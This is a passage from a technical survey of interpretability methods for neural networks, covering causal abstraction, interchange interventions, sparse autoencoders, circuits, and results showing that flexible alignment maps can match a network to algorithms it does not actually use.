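Asiaee tested the method on a network trained to compute a known formula, which is true when exactly one of "x₁ and x₂" and "x₃ or x₄" is true. A readable model of this formula needs only two intermediate variables. After the method reduced a layer from 64 units to 16, the network was 98.7% accurate and agreed with the original on 81.4% of swaps. Asiaee describes this as recovering the formula's structure, but the scores only measure agreement with the original network and with the right answers. They do not show that any unit, or group of units, stands for "x₁ and x₂". Someone would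 still have to propose that match and test it. Asiaee says the variables may support interpretation, but limits the formal claim to the network's computation.

### Sparse autoencoders as a source of variables

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for variables that are more meaningful than neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to reproduce another network's activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of feature values, nearly all of them zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector by adding up one direction per active feature, weighted by the feature's value. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features.

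Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could combine the first two with weights 3 and 4, or use the third alone with weight 5. Sparsity favours the third alone because it uses one direction instead of two. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) describes the hope that each feature will then correspond to a single concept.

The researcher chooses the layer, the texts, the number of features and how sparse they should be, but supplies no labels or algorithm. Training produces the features and their directions. A researcher can feed the reconstruction back into the language model and compare its predictions with the original model's to see how much the reconstruction loses. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) treats the model running on the reconstruction as a proxy for the original.

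The result is a list of candidate variables with a map from activations to their values. It has no mechanisms, so it doesn't predict how the features affect each other or the answer. The features may also be at the wrong level of detail. Goyal and colleagues cite a case in which "Einstein" splits into features such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", which makes it harder to intervene on the concept as a whole.

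A feature that is active when a behaviour occurs may not cause it. Suppose two features, A and B, are always equally active in the recorded texts. We can't tell from the records whether the network's answer depends on A, B or both, but removing A alone would have a different effect in each case. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) generalise this in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, proving that, without further assumptions about the network, no score based only on recorded activations and outputs can determine the effect of moving activations in a direction the records never cover.

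In one example from Guo and colleagues, the language model Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a discovery method ranked first barely changed this probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the change to the activations was only a quarter as large. Guo and colleagues picked this example after the main analysis, but the overall results agree with it. They predicted the effect of removing single features in four pairs of language models and autoencoders. Predictions based on the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each activation, got the direction of the change right in 91% to 97% of cases. Linear probes got it right in 17% to 35%, which is worse than guessing, probably because they use only the last token and so predict no change for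 a feature that is active only earlier in the text.

### Circuits built from features

To get closer to a causal model, researchers connect features into a circuit for one behaviour. The usual test sets everything outside the circuit to its average activation and measures how much of the behaviour remains:

faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (full model − nothing)

Faithfulness is measured against a baseline in which every unit is set to its average. If the full model scores "are" 4 points higher than "is", the circuit alone scores it 3.8 points higher, and the baseline scores the two equally, the faithfulness is 95%. A second test sets only the circuit's units to their averages and checks that the behaviour disappears.

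Small feature circuits can pass both tests, but so can circuits of ordinary neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of circuit on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier comparisons had favoured features. Arora and colleagues used the neurons inside each feed-forward block instead of the block's output, and a better method to estimate each unit's importance. With these changes, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect results, and neuron circuits were as small as feature circuits. The feature circuits could also include a variable with no interpretation, an error term for whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

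In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether circuits are specific to one task and consistent across its examples. In Gemma-2-2B, removing a task's own feature circuit reduced accuracy by much more than removing another task's circuit. The difference averaged 28.3% of the original accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neuron circuits. Features were only slightly more consistent than neurons. Across all the models tested, a median of only about 4% of the neurons in one example's circuit appeared in the circuits for at least half of the task's examples. Such a circuit matters for the task, but it isn't a stable description of how the model performs it. Li and Subramani call their results for features preliminary because they come from a single model.

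All of these tests show that certain units are needed. A high-level causal model must also predict what happens when a variable takes a different value, for instance that changing "plural" to "singular" turns "are" into "is". Arora and colleagues come closer to this with questions that require finding a city's state and then naming that state's capital. They found small groups of neurons that encode single steps, such as getting from the city to the state, and changed the network's answer by steering those neurons.

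### Concepts defined by their effect on responses

Goyal and colleagues look only for causal differentiating concepts, which are concepts that must change for the model to respond differently. The researcher chooses the number of concepts and divides the responses into classes, which can be done by clustering the model's output probabilities. The method then learns the map from activations to concepts. Sparse autoencoders, by contrast, are meant to capture everything in the activations, whether or not it affects the behaviour of interest.

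The running example is a model that reads a short biography and predicts whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It usually predicts yes for high-income occupations and no for low-income ones. For medium-income occupations, it predicts yes more often for men. Its responses therefore fall into four classes, explained by two concepts, occupation and gender.

The method trains a small layer on top of the model to predict the class from two numbers. Under Goyal and colleagues' assumptions, this alone would determine the concepts only up to a linear mixture, such as occupation plus gender and occupation minus gender. They therefore also require that each pair of classes has examples whose two numbers differ in only one coordinate, and that each coordinate is the one that differs for some pair. A man and a woman with medium-income occupations differ only in gender, so a mixture that changes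 both numbers violates this requirement. Goyal and colleagues prove that the concepts are identifiable up to order and scale if each concept separates some pair of classes on its own and the model's response depends on the concepts in a suitably linear way.

One test of the method used real biographies and simulated responses that depended only on gender and occupation. The method scored 0.86 with activations from Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well each learned coordinate captures only one concept. The two autoencoder features that best predicted the response scored at most 0.49 in any layer. Using the true labels to pick the best feature for each concept raised this to 0.76. The comparison favours the new method because the autoencoders never saw the response classes and the simulation was designed to satisfy the method's assumptions.

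Goyal and colleagues also applied the method to Llama's real refusals of harmful requests. They plotted harmful prompts, harmless prompts and prompts that only seem harmful, then interpreted the two learned coordinates as harmfulness and topic. The true concepts are unknown here, and Goyal and colleagues leave to future work the test of whether changing either coordinate inside Llama makes it start or stop refusing. The definition of a differentiating concept does refer to interventions, but these take place in an assumed high-level model.

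### Fitting symbolic structures to encodings

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, did carry out such interventions. Their method, DISCOVER, describes an input as a set of fillers in roles. In "cats chase dogs", the fillers are the three words and the roles are subject, verb and object. The researcher chooses the roles, and the method learns a vector for each filler f and each role r, along with a matrix W and a constant b, so that

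encoding ≈ W(sum over all pairs of f ⊗ r) + b

The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. In the simplest case, the fillers A, B and C are the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and the roles "first" and "second" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The list CA is then 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1). Changing it to BA means subtracting "C in first place", (3, 0), and adding "B in first place", (2, 0), which gives (2, 1).

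McCoy and colleagues first check whether a network still works when they replace its encodings with the formula's output. For small networks that reverse lists of letters, the formula worked almost perfectly when each role gave a letter's position from both ends of the list, but poorly when all letters had the same role. They then tested GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight language model, on six tasks involving arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. In every layer, they replaced the model's vectors for the variable part of the input with the formula's output. With roles designed for each task, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's.

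Next they edited single pairs. In "−2 + 3 × −4", they subtracted the vectors for 3 in its role and added those for 8 in the same role, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time, and moving an adjective from the object to the subject of a sentence worked 98.0%. The average across 31 types of edit was 90.3%. These results are stronger evidence than an equal score from distributed alignment search would be, because DISCOVER learns only to reproduce encodings and never trains on the results of interventions.

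The model might still store "C in third place" as a separate item, unrelated to C in other places. To test this, McCoy and colleagues left some pairs out of DISCOVER's training and used the learned vectors for the filler and the role to predict the missing encodings. If three pairs in a list are new and nothing connects fillers with roles systematically, one can only guess their order, with a one in six chance of being right. DISCOVER did substantially better than such guessing for almost all networks and tasks, but not for arithmetic in GPT-OSS.

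A good fit doesn't show that the network uses every distinction in the chosen roles. For example, roles based on position from both ends can also fit a network that counts only from the left. McCoy and colleagues accept this because they aim to show that some such structure exists and do not claim to have found the simplest one.

The fitted structure also covers only part of a causal model. Its variables describe the input, and the formula adds one term for each filler in its role. A model of the arithmetic would need a variable for the product 3 × −4 and a mechanism that adds −2 to it, but the formula has no separate term for that product. McCoy and colleagues leave open how networks build these encodings and how later computation uses them.

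## Whether any network can be matched to any causal model

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, a network that solves a task can be aligned with any algorithm that also solves it. For each such algorithm, there is an invertible map under which the network passes every interchange intervention, including swaps of several variables at once. So when a search for an alignment map fails, a more flexible map might still succeed. A perfect score under an unrestricted map is therefore no evidence for one of these algorithms over another.

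### How a map can do the algorithm's work

The maximum-finding network, with output Z = ½(Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃), failed the test for "compare and select". In that model, B records whether x₁ is the larger input, and the output is x₁ if it is and x₂ otherwise. Suppose the only inputs are (3, 5) and (5, 1). Running the model on (3, 5) with B's value from (5, 1) should give 3, and running it on (5, 1) with B's value from (3, 5) should give 1.

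An unrestricted map can make both swaps work. Give the activations for (3, 5) the new coordinates (1, 1, 1) and those for (5, 1) the coordinates (2, 2, 2), so that each coordinate identifies the input. Let the first coordinate stand for B, with 1 for false and 2 for true. The two swaps then produce (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2). No input has these coordinates, so the map can translate them back into whatever activations give the desired output:

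| | New coordinates | Activations (Y₁, Y₂, Y₃) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input (3, 5) | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 2, 8) | 5 |
| Input (5, 1) | (2, 2, 2) | (4, 0, 6) | 5 |
| (3, 5) with B from (5, 1) | (2, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 4) | 3 |
| (5, 1) with B from (3, 5) | (1, 2, 2) | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |

The network now passes every swap because whoever wrote the table did the selecting. It still adds the gap to the sum and halves the result.

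The trick also works for absurd algorithms, such as one that stores a copy of x₁, outputs the larger input if the copy still equals x₁, and outputs 100 otherwise. This algorithm is right on every ordinary input. Matching it only requires changing the activations in the last two rows to (1, 1, 198) and (2, 2, 196), which both give 100.

The proof extends this construction to any number of layers. Each layer has at least one coordinate that the interventions on that layer never swap. That coordinate's value identifies the input and any earlier interventions, so the map can always use it to look up what the algorithm would output.

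### The five premises

The theorem assumes the following:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.
2. No layer loses information about the input.
3. For every layer and every possible output, some activations in that layer produce that output, without a tie for first place.
4. The algorithm fits into the network. Each variable can have its own coordinate, causes come before effects, and every layer has a coordinate to spare.
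5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

The first premise holds for texts and digital images. It guarantees enough room for the map, because countably many inputs and swaps occupy a negligible part of a continuous activation space. Computers store activations with finite precision, so the space is finite and the proof is an idealisation. But a layer with thousands of activations still has far more possible states than any experiment will test.

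Networks can violate the second premise. For example, Y₁ alone does not determine the input, because it is 0 whenever x₁ is the smaller input. The three hidden units together do determine it. The activations (0, 2, 8) show that x₂ is larger by 2 and that the sum is 8, so the input was (3, 5). If the hidden layer kept only the maximum, both inputs in the table would have the same activations and no map could distinguish them. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely loses no information, if the numbers are exact and the activations at all text positions are considered together.

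An experiment tested whether trained networks satisfy the premise that different inputs produce different activations. In a network trained on the hierarchical equality task, no two of 1,280,000 random inputs produced the same activations. However, the smallest distance between any two inputs' activations was about 0.0003 in the third layer, compared with 0.085 between the inputs themselves. The network had almost merged inputs that agree on both equality relations. The activations remain distinct, as the premise requires, but their closeness makes the map that the proof describes very hard to learn.

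The third premise can fail in language models because they choose among tens of thousands of tokens using far fewer activations, so some tokens might never be the top prediction. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice. The fourth premise excludes algorithms with more consecutive steps than the network has layers. This is seldom a problem for the short algorithms that researchers propose for large models.

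Real models often violate the fifth premise, as Alpaca did on the price questions. The premise is necessary because replacing an input's activations with themselves changes nothing under any map, so no map can correct a mistake the model makes without intervention. But many researchers test only inputs that the model answers correctly, where the premise holds automatically, as Prakash and colleagues did with their stories about beliefs.

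### Learned maps and untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that gradient descent can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing flexibility on the hierarchical equality task. For the simplest, they left the neurons as they were and searched for the best groups of them. The next was a rotation, as in distributed alignment search. The most flexible was a reversible network, a neural network whose input can always be recomputed from its output.

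With rotations, the scores for the equality relations fell sharply in the third layer, as in the original experiment, but with the reversible network they were almost perfect in every layer. So the third layer still contains the information about these relations, but a rotation can't isolate it.

For one algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object, accuracy stayed at about 50% (chance) with every map, even though the theorem guarantees a perfect map if its premises hold. When Sutter and colleagues trained the reversible network on only 1,000 swaps, it scored over 99% on those swaps, but with the full 1,280,000 it could not exceed 55% even on the training data. They conclude that the reversible network was probably too small to represent such a complicated map.

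Other results go beyond the theorem because they cover networks that cannot do the task. In networks with random weights, the most flexible maps scored over 80% for the algorithm with both equality relations. This is possible because most swaps create a combination of coordinates that no input produces, and the map can learn where to send it, so in effect the map learns the task. Swapping inputs with themselves would show that the network cannot do the task, but a random sample of pairs contains almost no such swaps.

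The same happened in language models on indirect object identification, the task that GPT-2 performed in the earlier example about John and Mary. After "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. If a swap changes this variable from "second" to "first", the answer should change to "Kristi".

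Sutter and colleagues tested four sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. The models ranged from 31 to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task. With a reversible network as the map, the algorithm matched untrained models of every size perfectly. It also matched the two smaller trained models, though less well.

In the largest model, an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% at every checkpoint, although the model began to solve the task only after about 3,000 training steps. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score later in training. Rotations came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their score roughly followed the model's accuracy.

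### New names

The map in the toy example is a lookup table, which Sutter and colleagues call a form of extreme overfitting. Their learned maps did more than memorise, since they scored well on swaps that were not in the training data. However, the test sentences used the same names as the training sentences.

When the test used new names, even the flexible map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. The map still scored 100% on the trained model, where a rotation also did fairly well. Testing on new names therefore separated a network that had learned the task from one that had not. Sutter and colleagues ran this check on only one model size and one algorithm. The result also doesn't show that testing on new names would rule out a wrong algorithm in a network that solves the task, which is the case the theorem covers.

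### Linear maps are not immune

In their 2026 paper on parasite features, Sutter and colleagues show that linear maps can also match a network to an algorithm it doesn't use. Restricting the search to linear maps, as the results for rotations suggest, therefore doesn't rule out such matches.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, g and n. The value of g is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and it has no effect on the output. The model outputs "are" if n is above 0 and "is" otherwise. For a singular subject, n is −1, so "the man" gives (−1, −1) and "the woman" gives (1, −1). The model correctly outputs "is" in both cases.

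In the coordinates g and n − g, the man's sentence is (−1, 0) and the woman's is (1, −2). Replacing the man's first coordinate with the woman's gives (1, 0). Then n = 0 + 1 = 1, so the model writes "are". The swap suggests that the model uses the absurd rule "feminine subjects take plural verbs". The same swap in coordinates rotated by 45° has a weaker effect, raising n only from −1 to 0.

Sutter and colleagues looked for this absurd rule in Pythia-1B, using a rotation followed by an arbitrary invertible linear transformation of just two coordinates. The resulting swaps strongly shifted the verb towards the plural. Rotations alone also had some effect, but less consistently. Sutter and colleagues also prove that such a linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs into two sufficiently tight clusters and another controls the output. A similar theorem holds for rotations under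 stricter conditions. Requiring the map to be linear therefore makes false matches harder to obtain but doesn't rule them out.

### Putnam, Searle and the rock

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects the theorem to an older debate about what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. An early answer was that the system's states must correspond to the program's states in the right order. The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) objected that this condition is too easy to meet. Suppose a program goes through the states A, B and A, while a rock in the sun warms from 20 to 21 to 22 degrees. If 20 and 22 stand for A and 21 stands for B, then by this standard the rock is running the program.

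David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the system must also have separate parts whose causal relations mirror those of the computation. The rock fails this requirement because its temperature has no parts that correspond to the program's variables. Causal abstraction makes this idea precise by requiring interventions on the parts to have the predicted effects. Geiger and colleagues read the new theorem as a stronger triviality argument, in which networks can meet even the causal requirements for every algorithm that solves their task if any invertible map is allowed.

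They give an example in which a small recoding makes a circuit look like a different algorithm. The circuit, which solves hierarchical equality, computes D₁, whether the left pair matches, but never uses it. It computes its output, D₂, directly from all four objects. Because D₁ and D₂ are equal exactly when the right pair matches, one can instead describe the circuit by D₁ and "D₁ equals D₂". It then looks like the natural algorithm, which checks each pair and compares the results. But setting "the left pair matches" to false in that algorithm corresponds to more than fixing D₁ in the circuit. One must also replace the mechanism for D₂ with one that uses only the right pair.

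Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept that the circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, since the map specifies exactly which change to the circuit has which effect. But they deny that every such statement is a good explanation. Researchers want to know what a system will do with inputs they have not tried, or after further training. A child who uses the general algorithm to compare pairs of shapes and faces should also be able to compare pairs of arrows.

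By this standard, the lookup table for the maximum-finding network is a poor explanation because it has no entry for a new input such as (7, 2). The model based on the gap between the inputs applies to (7, 2) unchanged. It predicts that swapping its gap of 5 into (3, 5) gives ½(8 + 5) = 6.5, and the network does output ½(5 + 0 + 8) = 6.5.

Geiger and colleagues also consider it significant that Sutter and colleagues could not learn the required maps even with reversible networks, but this failure occurred only for the algorithm that stores the first object. For the other algorithms, reversible networks usually learned maps with high scores.

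### Ways to restrict the map

Researchers can limit the maps by relying on a theory of how networks store information. A linear map is appropriate if there is reason to think that a network stores a variable linearly. But a method that assumes linear storage can't test whether storage is linear. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the close link between the rotation scores and Pythia's accuracy supports the linear theory, though they admit they can't formalize this argument. Small recurrent networks are known to store some sequences non-linearly, and a rule that allowed only linear maps would miss such variables. Other philosophers would allow only "natural" maps, or maps that respect an independent account of what the internal states represent. Geiger and colleagues point out that such rules need a justification beyond the prediction of interventions.

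Another option is to limit or report the map's complexity. Researchers had the same debate about probes, because a powerful enough probe can memorise the labels it should find in the activations. They proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, or counting the bits needed to describe it, but never agreed on a solution. For alignment maps, the full curve of accuracy against complexity is more informative than a single score. In Pythia, the untrained model needed a complicated map, while the trained model needed a simple one. However, nobody has a principled rule for how much complexity is too much.

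The strictest option is to fix the map between variables and specific units before seeing any results, as interchange intervention training and Asiaee's mechanism reduction both do. A fixed map cannot supply computation that the network lacks, but it can lead researchers to reject a correct algorithm if the network stores its variables elsewhere.

### Networks trained under a fixed alignment

The theorem leaves intact the guarantee that comes with zero interchange loss, because the researcher chose the units in advance and kept their coordinates fixed, so only the weights could change to make the swaps succeed. But the theorem does affect any later attempt to find out which algorithm a network was trained to follow.

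Sutter and colleagues tested this with a task about three pairs of objects. The answer is "true" if the middle pair matches and at least one of the other pairs does. One algorithm computes "left and middle match" and "middle and right match", then joins them with "or". The other computes "middle matches" and "left or right matches", then joins them with "and". The researchers used interchange training to impose one algorithm on a network's second layer, froze the network, and tested it for both algorithms. The table gives approximate scores from that layer onward.

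| Imposed algorithm | Imposed algorithm, rotation | Other algorithm, rotation | Other algorithm, reversible network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joins with "or" | 100% | 75% | nearly 100% |
| Joins with "and" | 100% | 65% | 100% |

The imposed algorithm could be identified using either the original neurons or the rotations, while the reversible network matched either algorithm. Anyone who receives a network trained to follow an imposed algorithm should therefore receive the alignment used in training. Without it, they can still search for the algorithm, but a high score from a very flexible map would be almost no evidence that they had found it.

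### Learned variables

Methods that learn the high-level variables have even more freedom, because they learn the algorithm as well as the map. If any invertible map were allowed, agreement under interventions could not be used to choose between sets of variables. The choice has to depend on extra assumptions, such as the anchors and the limited number of connections that Saulus and colleagues require. The theorem is also less of a problem for their method because it uses the measured activations directly, without an alignment map. Adding a flexible map to handle concepts spread over many neurons would bring the problem back.

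Some non-linear changes of coordinates are harmless, however. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, consider a representation divided into blocks, each of which carries one high-level variable. They prove that invertible changes within a block, however non-linear, preserve every constructive abstraction built on the blocks. So does moving the coordinates to new positions while keeping track of which block they belong to. For instance, the earlier change to polar coordinates is harmless as long as the angle and the distance belong to the same block and the experimenter always sets them together.

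Any change of coordinates that mixes blocks breaks at least one such abstraction. Their example has two bits, X₁ and X₂, each its own block. The new coordinates are Y₂ = X₂ and Y₁, which is 1 if X₁ and X₂ differ and 0 if they are equal. Setting X₁ to 0 then means copying Y₂ into Y₁, so the intervention no longer sets a coordinate to a constant. Recovering X₁ also requires both new coordinates. The lookup table for the maximum-finding network mixes blocks in this way because every coordinate encodes the whole input.

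Zaghw and colleagues also moved interventions between separately trained networks. They trained a reference network and ten others to compress and reconstruct artificial data generated from two pairs of numbers. Four of the ten reconstructed the data well enough to use. When an edit to one block of the reference network was translated block by block into these four, it had nearly the intended effect in each, with a normalised error of at most 0.012. The researchers knew the true values and used labelled examples to match blocks with concepts. Finding the right blocks without such labels remains an open problem.

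## Whether a successful test identifies the network's own computation

Restricting the alignment map removes the guarantee that every correct algorithm will match the network. But even with a simple map, a high score may not identify how the network works. Several explanations may pass the same test, the tested inputs may be too similar to rule out a wrong explanation, or the swaps may produce activations that no real input produces.

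### Many explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for them to list possible explanations instead of searching for one. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Different algorithms can compute this, such as "(a or b) and not (a and b)" and "(a and not b) or (b and not a)".

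They first took two candidate algorithms and tried every group of neurons that might hold the algorithms' variables. They found 159 alignments with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm. They then started from the network instead and found 85 circuits that still gave the right answers after they removed everything else. On average, they could label a circuit's neurons with logical operations in about 536 ways, all consistent with the activations.

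Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four operations. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

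These counts somewhat overstate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues treat the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. The test is also unusually easy to pass because the task has only four inputs, apart from added noise, and therefore only 16 ordered pairs for swaps. A wrong algorithm would have more chances to fail on a task with more inputs. Still, two different algorithms got perfect scores in the same network.

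*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple case of two explanations that both pass the test. Suppose a network computes x − x + x using units P, Q and R, which each copy x, so that the output is P − Q + R. The proposed algorithm stores the input in one variable and outputs it. With a base input of 3 and a source input of 5, replacing P's value with its source value gives 5 − 3 + 3 = 5, and doing the same to R gives 3 − 3 + 5 = 5. Both units pass for every pair of inputs, so either could be the place where the network stores the input.

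Swapping the units that an explanation leaves out, as in strict interchange intervention training, exposes the problem, because swapping R would change nothing if P alone carried the input. Méloux and colleagues likewise suggest requiring a justification for every component that an explanation omits. This stricter requirement would rule out some explanations, but more than one might remain.

### When two explanations count as one

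Different explanations of the same network do not always conflict. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) disputes the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. It argues that researchers with different aims may need different decompositions, and should judge each by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention.

Geiger and colleagues' account of computational explanation uses a theorem that formalizes part of this idea. If a one-to-one function translates the complete states of a causal model into new variables, the translated model is an exact transformation of the original. For example, the maximum-finding network represents the inputs 3 and 5 by their gap, 2, and their sum, 8, but one could equally describe it by the larger number, 5, and the smaller, 3. Setting the gap to 4 while keeping the sum at 8 is the same as setting the larger number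 to 6 and the smaller to 2. Both descriptions give an output of 6, so neither is wrong.

This doesn't refute Méloux and colleagues' results, because they deliberately held both the aim and the way of simplifying fixed. They accept that science sometimes has to keep rival theories, such as the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different quantities but make the same predictions. If two explanations agree about every intervention, choosing between them is a matter of convenience. But "P alone carries the input" and "R alone carries the input" disagree about some interventions, and further swaps refute both.

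Sun and Toneva propose a different criterion, under which two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. "Compare and select" and the algorithm based on the gap are therefore different, since the maximum-finding network implements only the second. Nobody can check every network, so Sun and Toneva estimate whether two given networks share an interpretation, without writing that interpretation down:

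1. Make variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm unchanged.
2. Measure how well a linear transformation turns one network's activations into those of its own variant, and into those of the other network.
3. Count how often the variant is the closer match.

If both networks use the same algorithm, the variant should win only about half the time. The score is

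congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

where s is the number of wins in 2n comparisons. With 200 comparisons, 100 wins give a congruity of 1, 120 give 0.8 and 200 give 0.

Sun and Toneva measured congruity on indirect object identification, the task with John and Mary, as well as on the hand-written procedures for checking lists of numbers. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits for indirect object identification. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This suggests that a researcher could apply an explanation of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model to the 2.8-billion-parameter one.

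The method is less useful for choosing among explanations of a single network. It requires a circuit to determine which components to alter, and Méloux and colleagues' results suggest that many circuits may qualify. Sun and Toneva themselves consider a match with a proposed algorithm necessary but not sufficient for the network to use it.

More than one causal model can fit the same network. This matters most for testing, because the usual claim there is that the network uses one algorithm rather than another. If a network was trained to follow a chosen causal model, zero interchange loss shows that it does, even if other models also describe it. Causal models learned from low-level data can also have alternatives that fit equally well, except where assumptions such as anchors make their variables unique.

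### Two inputs that always agree

A wrong explanation can also pass because the test inputs never distinguish it from the right one. In a puzzle from an online discussion of causal abstraction, a network has inputs a and b. Unit P copies a, unit Q copies b, and the output copies P, so b has no effect on the output. The only inputs considered are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

The high-level model is a chain in which Y₂ copies Y₁ and Y₃ copies Y₂. The puzzle matches Y₁ with b, Y₂ with P, and Y₃ with the output. Matching Y₁ with a instead would be correct.

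| Input (a, b) | Intervention on P | b, P and output | Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | none | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (1, 1) | none | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| (0, 0) | set to 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| (1, 1) | set to 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| (1, 0), not tested | none | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The two models agree in all four tested cases, so the chain counts as a valid abstraction even though it wrongly makes b the cause of the output. They disagree only on inputs such as (1, 0), where the network outputs 1 and the chain predicts 0.

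The chain describes the network's mechanism wrongly even on the two permitted inputs, (0, 0) and (1, 1), which is why it predicts the wrong output for (1, 0). One might object that the models are equivalent on the permitted inputs and that nobody promised anything about other inputs. The puzzle's author answers that the purpose of looking inside a network is to learn its mechanism and then use that knowledge to predict outputs on new inputs. Adding the condition "valid only if a = b" to the explanation would make its predictions correct, but b still wouldn't produce the output.

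The author's answer is right about explanation, but no definition can make up for missing inputs. For any abstraction that holds on a finite set of inputs, one can construct a network that matches it on that set and differs from it on one further input. A definition can, however, require more interventions. A network's inputs are variables too, so an experimenter can set b to 1 and leave a at 0. The chain then predicts an output of 1, but the network outputs 0, so the explanation fails.

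Suppose every test sentence resembles "The key near the cabinet", with both nouns singular or both plural. An algorithm that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun would pass. "The keys near the cabinet" distinguishes this algorithm from the correct rule, which makes the verb agree with the subject. Here the researcher knows which two features to vary separately, but in ordinary text, features may coincide without anyone noticing.

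All three approaches have this problem when a and b are equal in every example. In interchange training, the network can reach zero loss on (0, 0) and (1, 1) using either a or b. This is easy to fix because the causal model gives the right answer for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the researcher can add both to the training data. When a method learns variables from recordings in which a and b never differ, it cannot determine which one matters until someone sets one of them separately.

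### A swap that works through a dormant unit

The swaps can create a route to the right answer that the network doesn't ordinarily use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x. Its hidden units are h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and its output is 2h₂ + h₃, so the input reaches the output only through h₃. They call h₁ disconnected because changing it never affects the output. They call h₂ dormant because it could affect the output but is 0 for every input.

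We now rotate the axes so that one coordinate combines h₁ and h₂ equally. Swapping that coordinate from a source of 5 into a base of 1 sets h₁ + h₂ to its source value of 5 and leaves h₁ − h₂ and h₃ at their base value of 1. So h₁ becomes 3, h₂ becomes 2, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

This is what swapping h₃ would give, although h₃ hasn't changed. The disconnected unit provides information about the source, and the dormant unit provides the influence on the output. Distributed alignment search can select such a coordinate because the outputs are correct.

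Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. They swapped activations between sentences that differ in the order of the first two names, to try to make the model predict the wrong name. They measured the percentage of the right name's lead that the swap removed, so a value above 100% means the wrong name was ahead on average. The table compares a feed-forward block in the middle of the network with the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to.

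| What they swapped | Reduction in the lead | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All of the block's activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the block loses most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, while the direction in the residual stream loses little. Swapping the whole block slightly increases the right name's lead. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, so finding such a direction is hardly evidence that the trained block stores the order of the names. They recommend searching in the residual stream and checking what a learned direction does beyond its effect on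 the output.

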